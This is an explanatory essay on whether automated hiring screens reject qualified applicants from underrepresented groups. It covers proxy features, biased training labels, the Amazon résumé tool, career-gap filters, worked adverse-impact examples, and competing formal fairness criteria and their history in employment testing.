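# Fairness in hiring algorithms: do screening models filter out qualified candidates from underrepresented groups?

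## How automated screening works and what it means to reject a qualified applicant

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank or filter job applications before a person decides whom to interview. A screening model is any software that does this, from a one-line rule about work permits to a large language model that grades résumés. Employers use it largely to handle high numbers of applications. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025).

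Screening models may turn away people who could do the job well, and may do so more often to people from underrepresented groups, meaning groups whose share of a job's applicants or hires is below their share of the people able to do it. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) describe a debate between optimists, who see software replacing biased recruiters, and pessimists, who see it automating those recruiters' discrimination. They consider it an open question which kinds of tool, if any, are less biased than the low-tech alternatives. The question is hard to answer partly because the tools differ a good deal and "the algorithm rejected qualified candidates" can mean several things.

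### The hiring funnel

Hiring moves from a job advertisement to applications, screening, interviews and an offer, with fewer people left at each stage. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes a typical screen in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for certain words, skills or qualifications and produces a score, a rank or a pass/fail result. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. An applicant who scores below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter opens the application.

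The screen acts only on people who applied, so it has no effect on those who never saw the advertisement or decided not to answer it. Interviewers then choose among the applicants it lets through. If a workforce has few women, the cause could therefore be the advertising, the screen, the interviews or some combination. Fabris and colleagues add a stage after hiring, evaluation, because vendors use performance ratings and length of service to build the next screening model.

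Some evidence suggests that most applications fail early in the hiring process. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 8,000 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who were out of work or wanted more hours. Those who had applied for jobs in the previous five years had sent an average of 25 applications, which led to about five invitations to a further round and 1.7 full-time offers. The figures do not separate rejections by software from rejections by recruiters, and they rely on what respondents remembered in spring 2020.

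### What the models take in and put out

The simplest screening model is a knock-out filter, which passes or fails an applicant on a single fact. Employers who spoke to the ICO for its *Key findings* called the yes/no versions "kill questions" and used them to ask, for instance, whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK. Few people object to that question, since the employer could not lawfully hire someone who answered no. Other filters rely on a guess about ability. Among employers with recruitment software that filters or ranks, 48% told Fuller and colleagues that they filtered candidates for middle-skills jobs (roughly, those that need some training but no four-year degree) on employment gaps of more than six months. The filter does not take in the reason for the gap, so a difficult pregnancy, a sick parent and a military spouse's relocation all produce the same fail, whatever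 else is on the résumé.

Résumé-matching software produces a finer-grained result, a match score that recruiters can use to sort applicants. It extracts skills, job titles and years of experience from each résumé and compares them with the job description. A fully qualified applicant can score low because they did the work under a different job title or described it in different words.

To train a classifier, the vendor or employer collects data on past applicants or current staff and gives each person a training label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The label might be whether the person was hired, was rated highly, or was still employed after a year. The fitted model then estimates how likely a new applicant is to have the same outcome. This saves anyone from having to define a good candidate, but the labels reflect the judgments of whoever made them. If managers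 underrated their female staff, a model trained on those ratings learns to predict ratings that are too low for women.

Some screening tools use games or video interviews as input. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a tool from the vendor Pymetrics, which sent applicants online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, focus and generosity (Stanford University, 2026). The employer received a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend" for each applicant (Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, 2026). Some game-based models estimate a score for each competency. Others, Fabris and colleagues note, measure how closely an applicant's play resembles that of desirable candidates such as current employees, which makes them classifiers that take gameplay as input. Video systems may use facial expressions,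 sentence length and tone of voice to infer personality. The ICO came across employers that used speech analysis in video interviews to predict personality types, but none that used emotion detection.

The newest kind of screening tool is a general-purpose language model instructed to score or rank applicants. The employer or vendor supplies the job description, one or more résumés and perhaps a scoring rubric, and the model returns a score, a ranking or a short written assessment. The model does not need to be trained on the employer's past hires. Any associations it has between kinds of people and kinds of work come from the large body of text it was trained on, and the employer has no practical way to inspect those associations.

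Employers often use several of these tools in sequence. In one example from the ICO, a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles first rejects applicants who fail the basic requirements, then gives the rest an assessment designed to measure personality traits. Applicants must pass both steps, so an audit of the assessment alone would miss anyone rejected at the first.

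### How many employers use them

The best recent American figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel between 5 and 23 December 2025. In that sample, 39% of organizations used AI in human resources and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in human resources. These numbers are approximate because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. "Recruiting" also includes scheduling interviews and placing advertisements, so the share of organizations that screen with AI is probably below 27%. An applicant's chance of being screened by AI may well be higher than that share, because large employers use AI more and receive more applications.

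Surveys find higher AI use when they ask about it more broadly. In *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Bramwell reports a 2026 poll of 1,000 hiring managers, conducted for the résumé company Resume Genius, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications.

A much larger figure, 90%, is widely repeated, but it probably comes from a survey that did not measure AI use. Stanford HAI gives it as the share of US employers that use AI screening tools, and the World Economic Forum says "more than 90%" of employers use automated systems to filter or rank applicants. Neither cites a source. In the most likely source, Fuller and colleagues asked employers in January and February 2020 whether their recruitment software filtered or ranked candidates. Ninety-four percent said yes for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills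 jobs, but only employers who had such software answered, and they made up 63% of those surveyed (75% in the United States). This means about 59% of all employers surveyed (94% of 63%) used software to filter or rank candidates for middle-skills jobs. Employers could also have answered yes if their software only applied a simple rule about degrees.

### Whether a low score is a rejection

Recruiters and vendors often say that the software only sorts applicants and that people do the rejecting. Surveys conflict on this point. HR Gazette's *Resume Screening* reports that Enhancv, a résumé company, interviewed 25 recruiters. All 25 used knock-out questions, but only two had set their systems to reject on content, for example on a match score under 75%. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants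 before a human reviews them. That figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 1,000 human-resources employees, which MyPerfectResume describes in *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*. Twenty-five interviews are too few to generalize from, and the larger poll may be counting knock-out questions as AI, which would explain some of the gap. Both surveys come from companies that sell help with résumés.

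Evidence from the British regulator, the ICO, suggests that sorting candidates can differ little from rejecting them. In a case study from its *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated decisions because the manager merely rubber-stamps them. It talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many of those that automate recruitment are likely relying on such decisions. The employers had volunteered, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is across the economy.

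Reading 10,000 applications at two minutes each takes 333 hours, more than eight weeks of full-time work for one person. A recruiter who reads from the top of a ranked list and stops after finding enough good people has rejected everyone further down, even if the system never labeled them as rejected. "Passing the screen" therefore has to mean something like having a recruiter actually read the application or moving to the next stage, and it matters which of these a given study counted.

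### Three claims that sound alike

A screen may pass a smaller share of one group than of another, it may reject qualified people, and it may reject qualified members of one group more often than qualified members of another. These three claims are easily confused, but they need different evidence. Pass counts by group are enough to establish the first. The second requires some way of telling whether the rejected people could have done the job well, which is what "qualified" means here and which researchers can only approximate. The third requires both kinds of evidence.

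There is decent evidence that screens reject qualified people in general. Fuller and colleagues asked employers with recruitment software whether their hiring systems filtered out people who could do the job but did not fit the exact criteria. For high-skills jobs, 88% said yes, and for middle-skills jobs, 94% did. Those figures include employers who answered "sometimes", and they reflect employers' opinions, with no check on the rejected applicants. Still, any screen that works from a page or two of information will make mistakes, as will any recruiter. Fairness depends on who bears those mistakes, and the employers' answers do not cover race or sex.

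### One pool of 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical example shows how much we can learn from pass counts. Suppose 700 people from group A and 300 from group B apply for one kind of job, and the screen passes 350 from A and 114 from B.

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass. It is 50% for group A (350 of 700) and 38% for group B (114 of 300). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which for B is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb with limited legal force, a ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny. Group B falls just short of that threshold. Six more passes would have raised its selection rate to 40% and its impact ratio to exactly 0.8.

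A gap like this could also be luck, and a significance test estimates how easily. If the two groups had the same underlying chance of passing, the best estimate of it would be the overall rate, 464/1,000 or 0.464. The test divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap in groups this large:

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √[0.464 × 0.536 × (1/700 + 1/300)] = 0.12 / 0.0344 ≈ 3.5

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. At a z of 3.5, chance alone would produce a gap this wide, in either direction, about once in 2,000 such pools. The ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant, so the screen shows adverse impact.

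The two tests can disagree. With the six extra passes, the ratio would meet the four-fifths threshold while z stayed at 2.9. In a pool of 70 and 30 applicants with 35 and 11 passing, the ratio would be worse, at 0.73, but z would be only 1.2, too low to rule out chance. Small employers can use a screen with unequal pass rates for years without producing a statistically significant result.

The employer does not know how many applicants in each group are qualified. Below are three possibilities, all of which fit the same pass counts. The percentages are false rejection rates, the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the screen rejects.

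| | Qualified in A | Of these, rejected | Qualified in B | Of these, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 350 | 0 (0%) | 114 | 0 (0%) |
| Case 2 | 400 | 100 (25%) | 120 | 30 (25%) |
| Case 3 | 420 | 70 (17%) | 180 | 66 (37%) |

In case 1, the screen makes no mistakes. The gap in selection rates comes entirely from a difference in the share of each group's applicants who are qualified, which may itself have unfair causes that precede the screening. In case 2, the screen rejects 130 qualified people, with the errors spread evenly across the two groups. In case 3, 60% of applicants in each group are qualified, but a qualified applicant from B is more than twice as likely to be rejected as one from A. The impact ratio is 0.76 and z is 3.5 in all three cases.

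Equal selection rates don't prove that a screen treats qualified applicants equally, either. Suppose 150 people from B pass, so that both groups have a selection rate of 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. If all 350 of A's qualified applicants passed but only 150 of B's 200 did, the screen rejected a quarter of B's qualified applicants and none of A's.

These cases differ in how the rejected applicants would have performed, which an employer almost never learns because it did not hire them. Fairness criteria that depend on who is qualified all require this missing information. Researchers use substitutes for it, such as identical résumés under different names or the judgment of human experts, and the strength of any finding about qualified applicants depends on how good the substitute is.

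## How proxy features exclude applicants when race and sex are left out

Employers generally withhold race and sex from their screening models. The models can still score groups differently because résumés contain many proxy features, inputs that carry information about a protected trait without naming it. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) gives the example of a degree from Wellesley, a women's college, which almost completely reveals an applicant's sex. A postcode indicates something about race wherever racial groups live in different neighborhoods. These features harm qualified applicants when they lower scores for reasons that have little to do with how well someone would do the job.

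### Deleting a field leaves the information behind

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, discuss this problem as redundant encoding, in which several other fields together contain much the same information as the deleted one. Even if each field is only a weak clue, a few of them can make an applicant's sex easy to guess. Suppose half of a job's applicants are women, and that 35% of the women but only 15% of the men have a career gap of more than six months. A gap then raises the odds that an applicant is a woman from 1:1 to 2.33:1, a probability of 70%. If the applicant also belonged to a college club that is three times as common among women and took a degree that is twice as common among women, the odds rise to 14:1 (2.33 × 3 × 2), a probability of 93%. This multiplication assumes that the three features are unrelated within each sex. Real features often overlap,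 so three of them would reveal somewhat less, but a résumé contains many more.

Proxy features can disadvantage women even if the model never infers anyone's sex. Training weights each feature by how much it helps predict the training label. If women in the data received the good label less often, features common among women tend to get lower weights, which together have much of the effect that the deleted sex field would have had. Other kinds of input can have the same effect. Fabris and colleagues point to voice timbre in recorded interviews as a possible proxy for gender, and to names and spoken languages on CVs as clues to a migration background.

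Proxies for race and sex are hard to remove. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a model trained without the obvious proxies will use less intuitive ones. Removing every correlated feature could also make the model's predictions worse, because some of these features may be highly predictive of performance, as Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) point out in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*.

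Even when other features carry information about sex, a model uses it only if it helps to predict the training label. Whether redundant encoding leads to rejections therefore depends heavily on where the labels came from.

### Labels that record old preferences

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission the example of an employer that has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions learns to score those degrees lower, even if no one at the company today shares the preference.

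Suppose half the men and half the women who applied in the past were qualified, and recruiters interviewed 80% of the qualified men, 50% of the qualified women and nobody else. In the resulting data, 40% of men and 25% of women have a positive label. A model trained on this data that can infer sex from the résumés will score women lower, and the lower scores correctly predict what those recruiters would have done. The bias is hard to catch because vendors commonly test a model on past decisions held back from training. Those decisions contain the same preference, so the biased model does well.

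Performance ratings can be biased too. Fabris and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes about competence can lower the ratings of female and Black employees. Groups with few members in management may also get lower ratings, because employees who get on well with their manager tend to be rated higher. Length of service is less subjective, but Salem and colleagues note that retention can vary with the work environment. If women leave a hostile team sooner, a model trained on length of service will associate shorter service with women rather than with the team's hostility.

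### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

The best-known case is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the mid-2010s. The Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes it, based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Beginning in 2014, a team that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and taught them to recognize some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. It was trained on ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, most of them from men.

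By 2015 Amazon had realized that its résumé-rating tool was not gender-neutral for software and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills common across applicants, such as writing code in various languages, and favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team behind the tool by early 2017.

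The verbs illustrate redundant encoding well, since few people listing proxies for sex would think of "executed". But Dastin does not say which outcome the models learned to predict, so we can't tell from his story whether they learned from biased past decisions or simply from data with too few women. It is also unclear whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The episode shows that a well-funded engineering team can build such a model by accident, but it is little evidence of how often employers use one.

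### Too few past hires

A shortage of examples causes errors even if every past decision was fair. Suppose 60% of an employer's past hires with a certain credential did well in the job. The 95% margin of error on that figure is about 2 percentage points if there were 2,000 such hires, but about 21 points if there were 20. With only 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 81%.

Errors of this kind go in both directions, but with a selective screen they often don't balance out. Many models deal with sparse data by pulling uncertain estimates toward the overall average, which is sensible if the aim is to be right on average. An excellent applicant with an unusual background then gets a middling score and is rejected if only the top tenth pass. Weak applicants with the same background have their scores raised to the middle, but they are still rejected.

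A model can also learn the wrong pattern from sparse data. Barocas and Selbst imagine a job where many younger employees and a few older ones excel, but the two groups have different credentials. The model will learn to favor the younger group's credentials because younger employees account for most of the successes. Collecting more records of young employees won't fix this. The passage of time won't either, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed unless it deliberately interviews some people the model is unsure about.

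### One feature, different meanings

Even with accurate labels and plenty of data, a feature such as the name of an applicant's college can predict performance differently in different groups. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified. In group A, 60% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones attended a college on the employer's preferred list. In group B, where fewer families could afford those colleges, the figures are 30% and 10%.

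In both groups, 75% of applicants who attended a listed college are qualified. Among those who did not, 33% of group A and 44% of group B are qualified. An employer that passes only applicants from listed colleges rejects 40% of the qualified applicants in A and 70% of those in B. More detailed information about applicants' skills would reduce these errors, but Barocas and Selbst observe that employers may keep relying on credentials because a college name costs them nothing.

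Test scores raise a similar problem. Salem and colleagues name McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and Amazon among the employers known to have screened applicants on the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, even when they had advanced degrees. In 2015, the average reading score was 433 for students with family incomes below $20,000 and 570 for those above $200,000. A worse education might also affect poorer applicants' work, so this gap doesn't prove that the SAT underrates them. It would underrate them if, say, those who scored 600 outperformed richer applicants with the same score. Salem and colleagues discuss a model of bias in which scores rank people correctly within each group but not across groups. If this model is right for the SAT, a single cutoff rejects some applicants who are more able than some who pass.

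### The career-gap filter

An employer can also add a proxy to its system by hand. Fuller and colleagues found wide use of a filter that automatically rejects applicants with career gaps. This filter needs no training data, and an employer can switch it on without checking it against job performance. Women probably have such gaps more often, because they do more of the caring that interrupts careers. Fuller and colleagues report that about nine in ten Americans who worked part time because of child or family care were women.

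If 15% of men and 35% of women have an employment gap of more than six months, as in the earlier figures, a filter that rejects applicants with such gaps passes 85% of the men and 65% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Whether that is a good reason to drop the filter depends on how well a gap predicts job performance.

Suppose an employment gap is unrelated to qualification, so 60% of applicants are qualified whether or not they have one. The filter then rejects 90 of the 600 qualified men (15%) and 210 of the 600 qualified women (35%). Of the applicants it passes, 60% are qualified, the same share as before. The employer has fewer résumés to read, but rejecting applicants at random would also achieve that, without treating men and women differently.

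Now suppose a gap strongly predicts that an applicant is unqualified, so that 60% of applicants without a gap are qualified but only 10% of those with one are. The filter rejects 15 of 525 qualified men (3%) and 35 of 425 qualified women (8%). The impact ratio is still 0.76, and a qualified woman is still more likely than a qualified man to be rejected. But the filter also raises the qualified share of the pool from 47.5% to 60%, which gives the employer a real argument for using it.

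The link between employment gaps and job performance could also differ by sex. If men's gaps more often followed a dismissal and women's more often followed a birth, a gap might predict poor performance in men but not in women. Asking applicants why they took time off would then be more useful than counting the months. Fuller and colleagues found that employers associate recent experience with better professional skills, but the researchers offer no performance data to test that belief.

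### What employers said about their own filters

The same survey, *Hidden Workers*, is the usual source for the claim that screening software rejects qualified people. Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture surveyed 2,275 executives at companies with at least 50 employees. A large majority thought their hiring systems filtered out capable people, and they split fairly evenly on whether this happened "always", "often" or "sometimes". Among business leaders asked what share of middle-skills candidates the filters eliminated, 78% said half or more.

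These answers are some evidence, since executives have no obvious reason to criticize their own hiring. But the respondents were chief executives and senior human-resources staff, who probably see few rejected applications. The question was also about the company's "hiring system", which includes its recruiters as well as its software. A survey like this can establish that employers distrust their filters, but not how many qualified people the filters reject.

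Some of the survey's less famous answers are better evidence because they concern people the employers had actually hired. Of the business leaders surveyed, 47% said that half or fewer of their middle-skills hires in the previous three years had met every requirement in the job posting. And 72% of employers said that when they needed a new posting for such a job, they reused the old one with slight changes at most. Many listed requirements seem to be there out of habit, and employers seem to waive them when they like a candidate. A filter that enforces them strictly would reject people the same employer would otherwise have hired. But the survey has no data on how well those hires performed.

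Fuller and colleagues estimated the report's most quoted number, 27 million hidden workers in the United States, from labor-force statistics. They began with 12.3 million people who were long-term unemployed, were out of the labor force but wanted a job, or worked part time for economic reasons. They then added people likely to move into full-time work within a year, and finally people who might do so if sex, family income, disability and caring duties no longer held them back. Of the resulting 27.4 million, 63% already had part-time jobs and another third were not looking for work. The World Economic Forum's *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021) presented the figure as the number of people whom automated systems were keeping out of full-time work, but the calculation does not depend on what screening software does, so it does not measure rejections.

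### What makes a feature a proxy

Almost everything on a résumé correlates with some protected trait, so an employer that removed every correlated feature would have little left to assess. Someone has to decide which correlations matter, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to do so. Hellman sorts their answers into those based on statistics, history and intention.

Under Prince and Schwarcz's statistical test, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait, so it stops predicting the outcome once an analyst controls for that trait. Suppose a women's-college degree predicts low ratings only because managers underrate women. Among women, the degree then predicts nothing, so it counts as a proxy. Hellman objects that the test is too narrow. A lender's model that uses postcodes might disproportionately reject Black and Latino borrowers.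 But postcodes also reflect income and wealth, so they would still predict repayment after controlling for race and would not count as a proxy.

Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, also rejects correlation as the test for a proxy and instead considers whether discrimination against a group explains why the algorithm selects the people it does. A postcode counts as a proxy if past housing discrimination explains who lives there. Hellman points out that, on this theory, a feature could be a proxy for race even if it no longer correlates with race. Hellman's counterexample is an insurer whose model uses membership in an online support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership seems an obvious proxy for genetic risk, but people would join such groups even in a society that had never mistreated them.

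Under American constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil-service jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, almost no features in machine-learning models are proxies, since hardly anyone intends a model to exclude women.

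Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, challenges an assumption behind much of the technical work, that race is a cause whose effects researchers can isolate. The assumption seems natural in a correspondence test, where researchers change a race-coded name, leave the rest of the résumé alone, and attribute any difference in callbacks to race (*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). It is much less clear what to change when a model never sees names, because race may have affected the applicant's neighborhood, college and job history. Hu argues that approaches based on sorting out the causal effects of race fail, and instead proposes a constructivist theory, which holds that social arrangements make race what it is. If where people can live and study is part of what their race consists in, a decision based on those facts may already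 be a decision based on race, without any need to treat them as proxies.

A feature can be both a proxy for a protected group and a legitimate predictor. Barocas and Selbst describe a tool from the vendor Evolv that predicted which employees would soon quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv stopped using it because residential segregation could make distance a proxy for race, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst call models of this kind "too good", because the harm comes from an accurate prediction. They see no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected group to be worrying, or how relevant it must be to the job to be worth using anyway.

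Hellman suggests using "proxy" to describe how strongly an employer must justify using a feature. If distance from work is a proxy for race, an employer needs as strong a reason to screen on it as to screen on race itself. Slightly lower turnover would rarely be a strong enough reason, but Hellman does not think using a proxy is always wrong.

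## Competing fairness criteria and why they conflict

Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of a fair screen, and one screen can meet some of them while failing others. Suppose that in the earlier pool of 700 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified. In both groups, the screen passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. It therefore passes 280 qualified and 70 unqualified applicants from A, and 72 qualified and 42 unqualified applicants from B. The totals are 350 and 114, as before, so the impact ratio is again 0.76.

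This screen makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but applicants from group B pass less often, and those who pass are less likely to be qualified than those who pass from the other group. Whether the screen is unfair to B depends on which of these properties matter.

### Comparing groups

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(pass | A) = P(pass | B)

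The left side is the probability that an applicant from group A passes. The example fails this test because the pass rates are 50% and 38%. The moral idea is that a screen should not change the mix of groups it receives. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) describes demographic parity as a way to keep hiring from introducing bias, though it does not correct existing disparities among applicants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes it as well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for selecting groups at equal rates.

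Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), the best-known critics of demographic parity, point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that an employer could meet it by picking qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B. This can happen by accident if there is little data on B. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect screen whenever the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified. If 50% of A and 30% of B are qualified, for example, a perfect screen would pass the two groups at those different rates.

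Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity instead, which compares only the qualified applicants:

P(pass | qualified, A) = P(pass | qualified, B)

This is the same as requiring equal false rejection rates. The example meets this criterion, since the screen rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each group (70 people from A and 18 from B). The moral idea is that people who can do the job should have the same chance of passing, whatever their group. The criterion also gives the employer a reason to collect better information. If a model is bad at recognizing qualified applicants from B, the employer has to pass more people from B, including some unqualified ones, until the rates match.

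Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition:

P(pass | unqualified, A) = P(pass | unqualified, B)

Under equalized odds, group membership can be related to the decision only through qualification. An employer can't make up for a model that works badly on group B by advancing unqualified applicants from that group. The example also meets this criterion, at 20% in each group.

Predictive parity reverses the condition and looks at who is qualified among those who pass:

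P(qualified | pass, A) = P(qualified | pass, B)

The example fails predictive parity, because only 63% of the applicants who pass in group B are qualified, against 80% in the other group. The argument for predictive parity is that a pass should mean the same thing for everyone. If it doesn't, a recruiter who knows this has a reason to trust B's passes less. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, make that argument for calibration, a related criterion for scores. A score is calibrated if, within each group, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for other scores.

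Philosophers have supported calibration more than the other statistical criteria, but they disagree about it. Brian Hedden has questioned whether a fair system needs to meet the most widely used criteria. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine-learning systems in use. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a philosophy chapter, rejects the idea that fairness requires calibration, because we don't usually think a lack of it makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

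### Comparing individuals

All four criteria above are about averages, so they allow an employer to treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness to prevent this:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the difference between applicants x and y for the purposes of the job, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) and M(y) are their chances of each outcome, and D is the difference between those chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of passing, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%. A hard cutoff breaks this rule because it always passes an applicant just above it and always rejects a nearly identical one just below it. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow some randomness in the decisions.

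The moral idea behind individual fairness is old, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's "justice as consistency". But it is hard to choose a metric for how similar two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) builds one for a sample of job applicants. One component is the difference in two applicants' years of experience, divided by the largest difference in the data. If the largest difference is 20 years, applicants with six and eight years of experience are 0.1 apart on that component. A woman who spent two years caring for a child would then count as different from a man who didn't, even if she works just as well. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization could supply it. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees demographic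 parity only if the two groups are similar under the chosen metric.

Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with the person they would have been in another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it with a formula that, for a pass/fail screen, amounts to:

P(pass if group were A | x, A) = P(pass if group were B | x, A)

Both sides are about an applicant from A with résumé x. The left side is their chance of passing as they are, and the right side is their chance if they had belonged to B, including any changes that belonging to B would have caused. This goes further than swapping the name on a résumé. If a woman has a career gap that she would not have had as a man, the comparison is with a man who has no gap. A screen could therefore give identical résumés the same result and still fail this criterion.

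The moral idea behind this criterion is that nobody should get a worse decision because of their group, even indirectly. Kusner and colleagues show that a model meets the criterion if it uses only information that group membership does not affect. Few things on a résumé clearly qualify, so a modeler would have to use a causal model to estimate hidden traits such as ability.

Leaving group membership out of a model can even cause it to violate a fairness criterion. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges owners of red cars more because aggressive drivers prefer red. Members of one race also prefer red but are no more aggressive than other drivers, so the insurer overcharges them. Including race in the model lets the insurer separate the two reasons for buying a red car and remove the overcharge.

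Counterfactual fairness depends heavily on the causal model, so Hu's objection to treating race as a separable cause applies here. Researchers also disagree about whether it is a distinct criterion. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that meets it also meets demographic parity, and that any algorithm that meets demographic parity can be trivially modified to meet it. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that several causal models can fit the same data and disagree about which predictions are fair. For any screen with equal selection rates, a critic could pick a causal model that fits the data and makes the screen counterfactually unfair. Silva helped invent the criterion, but the reply also exposes its main weakness for auditing, which is that data alone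 can't settle whether a screen meets it.

### The earlier debate over employment tests

American psychologists had a similar argument after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought scrutiny to the tests that employers and colleges used. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found several of today's fairness criteria in the literature from that period. In 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. Hutchinson and Mitchell consider this definition a special case of individual fairness.

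Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a report that became a journal article in 1968, looked at errors of prediction. Draw one line through everyone's data to predict later performance from test scores. The test is biased if the line consistently predicts too high or too low for one group. An unbiased test therefore meets this condition:

E(performance | score, A) = E(performance | score, B)

where E means the average. This is close to calibration, and its appeal is similar: equal scores should predict equal performance. Cleary compared SAT scores with the college grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At two of them, the lines did not differ significantly. At the third, the scores predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

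Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that what matters is how an employer uses a test. Under Thorndike's criterion, the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who could succeed:

P(pass | A) / P(qualified | A) = P(pass | B) / P(qualified | B)

In the example, the ratio is 50/50 = 1 for A and 38/30 = 1.27 for B. By this standard, the screen selects too many people from B, although it appears to select too few when judged by its impact ratio.

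In the same year, Richard Darlington put these ideas into a common form by calculating how strongly test scores could correlate with group membership and still count as fair. If job performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores, Cleary's criterion requires a correlation of 0.4 between group and test score (0.2 / 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition requires 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), and a fourth, essentially demographic parity, requires zero. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test is perfect or performance is unrelated to group. Oddly, the worse a test predicts performance, the larger the group difference that Cleary's criterion accepts as fair.

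Equal opportunity comes from Cole (1972), in *Bias in Selection*, which a journal published the following year. Cole argued that people who could succeed if selected deserve the same chance of selection in every group, and gave the formula that Hardt and colleagues arrived at in 2016. The formula is also consistent with Darlington's third definition. Cole's objection to criteria like Cleary's was that they protect the institution. If a test predicts poorly for one group, even that group's high scorers get cautious predictions, and the institution passes them over because of its own bad test. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, similarly argues that most current definitions encode the interests of decision-makers.

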